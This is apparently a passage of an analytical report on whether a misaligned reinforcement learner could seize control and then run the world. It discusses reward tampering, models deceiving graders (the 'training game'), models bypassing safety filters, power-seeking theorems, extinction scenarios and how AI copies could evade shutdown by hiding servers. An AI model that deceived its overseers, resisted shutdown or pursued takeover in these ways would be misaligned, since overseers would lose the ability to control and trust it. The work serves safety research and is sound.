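# Could a misaligned reinforcement learner take over the world and keep it running?

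## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and over many rounds shifts toward whatever behaviour scored well. Developers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and, now, the large AI models that hold conversations and write software. A system trained this way could end up pursuing something its developers never intended, and if it were capable enough, it might try to take power away from people to get it. This section separates whether it could succeed from whether it could then keep the power plants, chip factories and mines running, which people run now, because the two questions depend on different facts.

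A 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, raised both questions in a few paragraphs. It started from a prize competition in which Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that would shift the fund's estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance that, if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through loss of control of it. AGI here means roughly AI systems that can cheaply do any job a person can.

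A pseudonymous user, yieldthought, replied with *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (2022). "High-order bit" is programmers' slang for the part of a number that matters most. The paper argues that somebody will use a very capable but not yet superhuman system for deliberate harm before any system can do great harm against its user's wishes, because AI improves in steps and each new system is available to a few people at first and soon to many. For example, the makers of the image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but when the freely available Stable Diffusion appeared, people promptly used it to make both. On this view the 15% is conditional on humanity first surviving the deliberate harm, and yieldthought put the unconditional figure "well below 5%".

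A commenter objected that misuse of a weaker system spares humanity the later problem only if the misuse itself threatens humanity's existence, and doubted that it would. The objection is a good one, because an earlier danger that most people survive leaves the later danger about as great as before, unless dealing with the first also removes the second. A reply disputed yieldthought's expectation that it would. The prediction about misuse has held up better. Underground marketplaces now sell packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

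Another commenter in the thread did not expect a misaligned reinforcement learner to succeed in taking over the world. The commenter also thought it very unlikely that one could survive alone after killing everyone, because running the entire world takes many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more competence than taking it over. When the commenter prompted GPT-3, an early language model, for a takeover plan, it produced a passable start, which was to attack infrastructure and then threaten people. When asked why the plan was a bad idea, it immediately described how hard the world is to run. The commenter admitted that both answers repeated things people had already written, so they illustrate the supposed gap in difficulty but aren't evidence for it.

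The same commenter was still afraid. Existing models are "like kindling", the commenter wrote, and a powerful reinforcement learner might suddenly make use of all of them. The result could resemble a plague, a form of life that is not adapted to the limits of its environment, grows very fast, and brings down most other life when it crashes. yieldthought didn't dispute the danger, but answered that if such an agent is possible, somebody will create one sooner by deliberately rewarding a system for destruction.

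### How a reinforcement learner learns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's *state* is the information it acts on, here only whether its battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. After each action, the robot receives a single number called a *reward*. It gets plus 1 for every can, and minus 3 if the battery dies and a person has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

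Rewards arrive at different times, so the total needs a rule for weighing later ones against earlier ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on.

A example with made-up numbers shows how γ affects the robot's choice. Suppose a search finds two cans on average and waiting brings none. A search on a high battery runs it down to low half the time, and a search on a low battery drains it completely three times in ten, for a reward of −3. With the battery low, searching brings an average immediate reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, and recharging brings 0. A robot with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so it searches. With γ = 0.9, recharging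 has the higher expected discounted total, about 12.4 compared with 12.0 for searching, because a high battery lets the robot search without risk on the next step.

The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards get. A steady reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent with a low discount factor would therefore lose little discounted reward if its takeover ended in collapse many steps later.

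*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) explains that the designer specifies the agent's goal and leaves the method to the learning process. For example, a designer can reward a robot for finding cans without telling it how to find them. This freedom is the technique's attraction and also its main hazard. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them while losing the game.

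Conversation fits the same scheme. In *Lecture 5* (2026), from a McGill University course, the state is everything the speakers have said so far and the action is the next word or sentence. The reward might be a grader's score, or a point for code that passes its tests. Today's language models reach this stage only after a long first one, *pretraining*, in which they learn from an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, followed by further training to shape the model's behaviour. It also covers reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend) in the model's reinforcement learning tasks.

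Pretraining gives the learner a large head start. Ding points out that an agent with broad prior knowledge can explore more sensibly and needs fewer trials. The 2022 commenter pictured a separate reinforcement learner that would make use of language models, but by 2026 the learner is usually a language model itself.

### Misalignment and control

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition, which includes any tendency toward behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody intended that output, so the chatbot was misaligned in the broader sense, but it may not have been pursuing any goal. A takeover would require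 a goal that the system kept across many steps and situations.

Training could produce such a goal in at least two ways. The reward may be wrong, as with the chess program that tries to capture pieces. Even with the right reward, the system may learn another goal that happened to earn high scores during training. One possibility is *reward-seeking*, in which a system acts to get a high score from whatever grades it rather than to do what its users want.

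Current models show plenty of the wide kind of misalignment and much less of the narrow kind. Anthropic found that its model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's motives, but it also means that a model can bypass safeguards without having a goal of its own.

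A misaligned system need not escape human control, since safety measures might hold it in check, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. People can also lose control in other ways, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes. Competition and misplaced trust might lead them to hand over one decision after another until they can no longer follow what the systems are doing. Researchers call this *passive* loss of control. A takeover by a misaligned reinforcement learner would be *active* loss of control, in which the AI itself works against human oversight.

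Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of the traits that active loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-copy, and judged the case "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The studies found some signs of most of the traits, but in artificial settings, so the results may not carry over to real use. They tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is already well out of date for the systems now in use.

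### Four outcomes that can come apart

Beckstead's 15% figure covered both extinction and a drastically curtailed future. People arguing about AI risk often fail to distinguish at least four outcomes, which differ in what an AI would need to cause them.

*Damage* is a large loss of life or wealth that leaves people in charge of what remains. For example, an AI agent might knock out a region's electricity for three weeks, causing patients to die and businesses to fail, before engineers cut the agent off and restore the supply. On a scale that Uuk and colleagues take from earlier work, this would be "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but possible to interrupt. Loss of control is "strict" when its consequences are both severe and very hard to interrupt.

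*Takeover*, at that far end, means that AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and people cannot take it back. It does not require that everyone die or that the AI can manage without people. An AI that controlled the world's weapons and payment systems could pay or threaten technicians to keep the power plants running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

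*Lasting rule by self-sufficient AI* requires more. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery such that, if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The machinery includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and repair that industry. Just to keep running, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace power equipment and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. They would also have to cope with shortages and with pollution and heat from their own factories.

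An AI might know how to do all of this and still not meet the definition because people had never put enough robots under its control. Self-sufficiency can also exist without takeover, since companies might automate the whole chain for profit while governments stayed in charge. And a self-sufficient AI that had taken over could rule billions of living people it no longer needed. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, though she says AI clearly had not reached that point when she wrote.

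*Extinction* is the death of every human being. An agent could cause it without governing anything, for example by releasing an engineered disease that kills everyone, after which its own computers would shut down because nobody would be left to maintain the power grid. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says that AI systems would seemingly need to be self-sufficient to carry out full extinction. That is true of an AI that intends to outlive humanity, but not of one that plans only a short way ahead or places no value on its own survival.

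### The claims to test

The 2022 reply contains three claims that evidence could support or weaken. One is that taking over requires much more ability than causing damage. This sounds obviously true, but AI could make up any fixed difference in ability if it improves fast enough. It matters how large the difference is, and whether the power to do damage can substitute for other abilities, for instance by frightening governments into giving in.

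The commenter also held that an AI could not sustain itself afterward, but had in mind an AI that had already killed everybody. That AI would need full self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. An AI that could get surviving people to work for it would need far less, so the objection is weakest against an AI that keeps people alive because they are useful.

The remaining claim is that a fast-growing agent could be catastrophic even if the sceptic is right that it could neither win control nor survive without people. The plague in the reply never gains control. It grows past what its surroundings can support and then collapses, a pattern ecologists call *overshoot*. People might not survive an AI's attempt to take over, even if the AI then collapsed in the same way. Models of fast growth give some idea of how much harm such an agent could do before it collapsed.

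## Theory: what a reinforcement learner would gain from taking over

A robot that earns a point for every soda can has no obvious reason to take over the world's governments. The 2022 commenter assumed that a powerful reinforcement learner would try to take over, and doubted only that it would succeed. Most of the theory on this subject is about how a harmless-looking reward could give a capable agent a reason to want control.

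### Taking control of the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most direct argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that has to work out from its observations what earns it reward. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives that reading as its reward.

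At first the number on the box always matches the number that reaches the camera, so as far as the agent can tell, its reward might depend on either one. A capable agent would think of both possibilities, and it could test them with a simple experiment, such as putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent has no reason to care about the box or the state of the world that the box measures, and it will try to make the camera read a 1.

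The agent is right that its reward depends on the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe the problem as an inability to distinguish a message (the reward) from what it refers to (whatever pleased the designers). If people send a large reward because they like something in the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no later observation can refute that.

Researchers call this kind of interference *wireheading*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares it to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. In the software equivalent, an agent replaces the program that computes its reward with one that always returns the maximum.

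An agent that cheats by holding a card in front of its own camera becomes dangerous if it wants the camera to see a 1 for ever. People might take the card away, and an asteroid or a cosmic ray might damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make such interruptions a little less likely, so it never has enough. It would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, they would have none left to live on.

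The argument rests on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent can think up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person can.
2. It acts rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it could gain by learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. It can test the two explanations without risking much reward.
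5. An agent with enough different actions available to it could, physically, gain lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent a reason to want control of its reward. Assumption 6 adds that the agent would be able to win that control, if winning is possible at all. Towards AI's summary of the paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, compares resisting such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players.

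The comparison is only partly convincing. Go players start from the same empty board, whereas people start with the power stations, the weapons and the off switches, and a stronger player can still lose from a bad enough position. If "sufficiently advanced" just means advanced enough to win anyway, the assumption is true by definition, but we still don't know how advanced the learner would have to be.

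Cohen and Hutter's article also doesn't discuss who would maintain the agent's defences. If people still ran the power stations, starving them would eventually cut the power to the camera, which is why some sceptics say that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. The article's argument is stronger for an agent that keeps people working until it can replace them.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways of avoiding the problem and have concerns about all of them. Designers could build agents that pursue only near-term rewards (*myopia*), so that a fortress is never worth building. They could train an agent to imitate people instead of maximising anything, or have it choose at random among the better things a person might do (*quantilization*). They could also make the agent averse to risk, or have it use people's behaviour to infer what they want (*inverse reinforcement learning*). Myopia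 and imitation both limit what the agent can achieve, so developers who want an agent to run a long project have a reason not to use them.

### What training puts into the learner

Cohen's agent learns what produces its reward and then wants exactly that. Training need not produce such an agent, because a system can pick up useful habits from being rewarded without ever representing the reward. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner made this objection in a widely read essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Two other accounts from the same period are more compatible with this objection, since in both the learner might end up wanting something other than reward.

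In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expected the first very capable systems to have three parts that learn. A *world model* predicts what will happen next, including what would follow from each possible action. A *value function* scores situations and ideas by how much reward they seem likely to lead to. A *planner* looks for plans whose predicted results score highly and carries them out. The programmers write only the reward function, which keeps correcting the value function as the system learns.

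Even if the programmers choose the right reward function, the value function may not match it, because it is estimated from past experience. For example, a robot trained to put soda cans in a bin might learn to value the clatter of a can landing, since that sound always came just before the reward. The planner would then use the robot's world model to find ways to produce more clatter, including ways that never occurred during training. A better world model makes the problem worse, because it gives the planner more ways to reach outcomes that the value function overestimates.

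Byrnes wrote before chatbots built on language models were widely used. Today's leading systems start from pretraining on text and don't divide neatly into these three parts, so his account is now mainly of historical interest. It still shows how a learner could end up with a goal that is neither what its designers wanted nor the reward itself.

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a setup closer to how companies train models now. Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains one large model, "Alex", to do many kinds of work on a computer, with people scoring the results. The scorers sometimes make mistakes. They might give high marks to a report that hides a failed experiment and low marks to one that admits it. A model that understands people well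 can predict these errors, so it will score higher by doing whatever the scorers will like than by always being honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". Penalising the lies that scorers notice may not help much, because it also teaches the model to lie only where nobody will notice.

In Cotra's scenario, Alex's best strategy during training is to please its graders. Its options change once the company puts many copies of it to work on research that people can't follow. If Alex cares about reward, the copies could secure more of it by seizing the computers that record it and keeping people away from them. If training has left Alex with some other goal, control would probably help with that too. Cotra did not present this as inevitable, since the argument assumes that companies are racing each other and take only the obvious precautions.

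The training game is the more convincing part of this account, since it requires only imperfect graders and a model that can predict them. The step to takeover is less convincing, because a model that learned to please graders on tasks lasting hours might not care about reward it would get years later. It would then have much less to gain from lasting control.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

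Both accounts rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved mathematical results in this direction. They used the same framework as the soda-can robot, with a reward attached to each state. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average, given uncertainty about which states will turn out to carry reward:

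Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The main results compare a state that offers more options with one that offers fewer. If the futures available from state A include a copy of all those available from state B, perhaps under different labels, then A has at least as much power as B for "most" reward functions, at any discount factor. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles will favour A as favour B. Turner and colleagues also proved that, under some further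 conditions, the action that leads to more options is optimal for most reward functions in the same sense.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever one it likes. Shutdown and the three other states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any order. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the reward of 4. It therefore stays on in three quarters of the possible orderings.

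Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best possible policy for its reward function, as Turner pointed out in a forum comment under the name TurnTrout, and training doesn't guarantee that. The result about actions applies only to choices that close off the alternatives, not to steps the agent can later undo. Turner had already conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that a relationship in an earlier set of results was "a bit tautological".

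The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that the theorems show less than people claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, which is much stronger than the other two. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

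On this reading, the theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open, not that they tend to disempower people. An agent could keep its options open for a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. It is also not obvious that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also describes a "Dreamland" that designers could offer an agent in place of shutdown. It is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It is hard to believe that designers could make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland, because a clever agent would notice that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another and would value the states about equally. But then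 the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do, which weakens the argument that agents will avoid shutdown, since that argument also depends on counting states.

The Dreamland example seems to me the most damaging of these objections, because it challenges the counting itself. Nobody chooses rewards by shuffling them at random. Thorstad (2024) argues similarly in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers will use some judgment about what to reward. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which rewards people will use and what training on them produces.

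Thorstad criticises an older model on similar grounds. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined an agent that divides its resources among regions of the universe. They proved that the agent will strip resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever that lets it achieve more elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit, it will still do this when the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad finds this true but unsurprising, and points out that designers could make the agent give a large weight to the region where people live. But they would need to know how to make a trained system care about people by a chosen amount, which is the part that alignment researchers find hard.

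Thorstad's positive case for optimism is weaker. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people would object to. But a model that cared only about its score would give the same answer, so the test is weak evidence about motives.

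The pessimist may also have less to prove than Thorstad asks. Thorstad wants evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. But the version of the argument he examines, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people and that the problem then grows until humanity loses control. The theorems don't establish even this weaker claim, but it is easier to support by other means.

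### When a takeover that ends in collapse still pays

Sceptics say that an AI that took over would soon break down. The calculation below illustrates whether that would deter it from trying. It is hypothetical and does not come from any of these works.

Suppose an agent can obey and receive a reward of r₀ at every step for ever. Alternatively, it can attempt a takeover, which succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it receives a larger reward r₁ at each step for T steps, until it breaks down and gets nothing more. If it fails, it gets nothing at all. Obeying is worth r₀/(1 − γ) in total. A successful takeover is worth r₁(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which the agent multiplies by p because it may fail. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so the attempt pays if

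p(1 − γ^T) > r₀/r₁

The left side is a threshold. If obedience earns a smaller fraction of the takeover reward than this, the agent does better by trying. With an even chance of success and a breakdown after 100 steps, the thresholds are:

| Discount factor γ | Threshold for r₀/r₁ | How many times larger than r₀ the takeover reward must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 21 |

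If the agent never broke down, the threshold would be 0.50 in every row. The prospect of breakdown therefore makes almost no difference to the agent with γ = 0.9, which gives almost no weight to rewards 100 steps away, but a large difference to the agent with γ = 0.999. The size of the effect depends on how the time to breakdown compares with the agent's horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the breakdown came after 10,000 steps, the threshold at γ = 0.999 would be almost exactly 0.50.

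So the prospect of later collapse deters patient agents more than impatient ones. This partly supports the commenter's fear of a plague-like agent that grows without regard to its own future. But an impatient agent is also less likely to plan a takeover if preparing for it means giving up current reward for a long time. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of the same reward now. A patient agent could plan that far ahead, but the threat of collapse gives it a reason to wait until it can maintain itself. The most worrying candidate for a takeover that later fails is a moderately patient agent, or one that wrongly believes it can cope without people.

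The model leaves out a good deal, including the case of an agent whose reward is already near its maximum. Such an agent has very little to gain from taking over except security. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and obedience earns 0.9 per step, then r₀/r₁ can't be lower than 0.9, and a takeover with an even chance of success doesn't raise the agent's expected return at any discount factor.

However, the model assumes that an obedient agent keeps its reward for ever, so it leaves out the value of security, which can be large. Suppose instead that at each step there is a 1% chance that its makers will shut down an obedient agent. At γ = 0.999, obedience is then worth about 91 times r₀, compared with 1,000 times r₀ before, and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.52. An agent that already earned the maximum reward would need about a 96% chance of success if its rule lasted 100 steps, but only about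 a 9% chance if its rule lasted for ever. Cohen's agent, which has an incentive to protect its camera, is in a similar situation. Whether it could keep the machinery running therefore affects how much it would gain from trying to take over.

A failed attempt may also set the agent back less than it does in the model. If nobody notices the attempt, the agent can go back to obeying and try again later. The discount factor is also part of the training method, and the trained system may weigh the future differently. Developers usually train language models on separate tasks and count only the rewards within each task. A system that cared only about its score on the current task would gain nothing from centuries of power, although it might still do serious harm to get that score.

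### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Cohen's argument and the calculation above both concern agents that want reward. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question. Wanting reward is also easy to confuse with the reward hacking that researchers have observed for years. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points. The program hacked its reward but could not seek it, because it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model works out what would score well and does that, which under supervision often means behaving well. It might notice that it could fake a passing result on a software test, but write a real solution because it expects the grader to catch the fake. Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy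 to fool.

The variety of tasks in modern training is one reason to expect more systems to reason about what will earn reward. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, presents a simple mathematical model in which a system can either do this or learn the particular behaviour that works in each environment. In the model, more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail, even if the system rarely does it at first, as long as the training is diverse enough to compensate.

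Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 100 rounds of practice if there are 10 environments, and 10 rounds if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can get practice in all 1,000 rounds either way. Adding environments therefore weakens the narrow tricks but not the general habit.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on December 3, 2026, makes this sort of reasoning more rigorous. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and released the paper. They checked the framework both in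 theory and on real models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Developers want variety because it makes models more useful, so if the prediction is right, they can't easily avoid the pressure. Researchers disagree about how far it has already shaped current models. Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, thinks models now tend to become reward-seekers, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in one openly documented model.

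Reward-seeking is also not the only strategy that works everywhere. Arithmetic does too, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out. Honesty might be another, and OpenAI reports some success in using reinforcement learning to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Varied training could spread these traits instead of reward-seeking if honest work reliably scores at least as well as work that only looks good to the grader. But honest work won't reliably score as well if graders make the kind of mistakes that Cotra described.

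## Scenario analyses: how much more takeover or extinction takes than damage

An agent may have good reasons to seek control and still lack the means. Researchers who study the means tend to use scenarios in which an AI is trying to kill or overpower everyone, and look for the point where it would fail. These scenarios are little help in estimating how likely an attempt is, but they give a rough idea of how much more an AI would need to take over or cause extinction than to do damage.

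### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

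They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

The team could not rule out extinction from a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore still have to kill about 99% of the survivors, who would also be the hardest people to reach, since communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening.

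Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls deliberate heating of the planet by industrial means "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

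The study dismissed one of the three threats, left one open and conceded that the third might prove it wrong. This supports the sceptics less than the study's reputation suggests. The study also considered the threats mostly one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable attacker might combine several. Even without a second attack, the survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

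The study's list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction is more useful. It has four items: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and don't notice, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. The study concludes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. It also considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

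The last requirement is a more detailed version of the 2022 commenter's objection. Killing the isolated survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse. By then the power stations and data centres would have lost their staff and, according to the paper, the infrastructure AI now runs on "would almost certainly shut down".

This reasoning fits the pandemic better than the deliberate heating. The Sociable reports only three minimum abilities for the heating, and surviving without people is not one of them, presumably because the planet would keep getting hotter after the machines had stopped. So the need for self-sufficiency is strongest when people can hide and wait, and weak when the harm continues by itself.

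The first requirement is also open to question. RAND says extinction is not plausible in its scenarios unless somebody intends it, but the agent Cohen and colleagues imagined would kill people only as a side effect of protecting its reward. Such an agent would have to win control first, and RAND did not study how an AI might do that.

### Winning control without killing most people

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, built its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), around this gap. The group points out that those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule. They show enough strength that the other side stops resisting. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about one in 7,800 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. If an AI could win control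 by killing so few people, it could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

A commenter objected that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reply was that a ruler would have other options, such as ordering one part of the population to attack another or having a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and would have no deadline.

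The Dutch example supports the claim that deaths are a poor measure of how hard it is to win control. Even counting the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the invasion, the toll was well under 0.1% of the population. Dutch officials then kept the country running under occupation. This matters for a machine that needs a workforce, because it shows that a conqueror can take over a working society with its workers still in place.

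Other features of 1940 do not carry over to an AI so easily. The bombing came on the fifth day of a ground invasion, when German troops already held much of the country. The threat to bomb more cities worked because an army was there to accept the surrender. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to get people to occupy the country for it. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money and hire them, or manipulate them through the media. Both are possible, but hired people can change sides, and they might do so quickly once they learned who was paying them.

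The German army also didn't need Dutch engineers for its own survival. An AI that runs on the public power grid would endanger itself by destroying the grid, which gives people something to bargain with. The threat could still work, since nuclear-armed states have long threatened each other with a war that would ruin both. People who surrender also usually expect to live. If they believed that an AI meant to kill them all later, as the Observatory fears, they would have little reason to give in, so the AI would have to hide that intention.

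The occupation also lasted only five years, because countries that Germany had not conquered drove it out. To keep control for good, an AI would have to subdue every country strong enough to defeat it or keep those countries from acting together, which Germany did not have to do to hold the Netherlands.

The reply is right on one important point, the order of events. The AI in RAND's scenario has to do without people almost immediately, because it begins by killing them. An AI that won control first could keep people working, so it would need the fourth ability on RAND's list only at the end. But it would also need the strength to make the whole world submit and to keep it that way, which RAND did not list.

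### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could become strong enough to overthrow humanity without being cleverer than people. He assumed only that they could do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer, and that they were all working together to overthrow humanity. He reasoned that they could win because there would be so many of them. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents overwhelming weapons or manipulates anyone it talks to.

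The calculation rests on the fact that training a large model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky used estimates from Ajeya Cotra for a human-level system that arrives in about 2036. They are in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic:

- Training the system takes about 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Running one copy at human speed takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years.

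It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number could reach billions.

People could still switch off the computers, so the copies would need some that people couldn't shut down. Karnofsky suggested they might recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. From there, they could build up weapons and robots until they were ready to act. Meanwhile, most AI systems would behave well, as most people do before a revolution, and by then AI systems might already be running much of the economy.

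Karnofsky also argued that a world that deliberately ran very few human-level systems would not necessarily be safer, because the first system to break out could use all the other computers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised on the argument, called this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". He was referring to spare computing power, whereas the 2022 commenter used the similar image of kindling for other AI models.

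**Training compute.** The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts a leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Both are far below the 10³⁰ that Karnofsky assumed. By his method, the same compute would run about 160,000 and 410,000 copies for a year, respectively. If human-level AI comes from a smaller training run than he assumed, it would arrive sooner but with far fewer copies.

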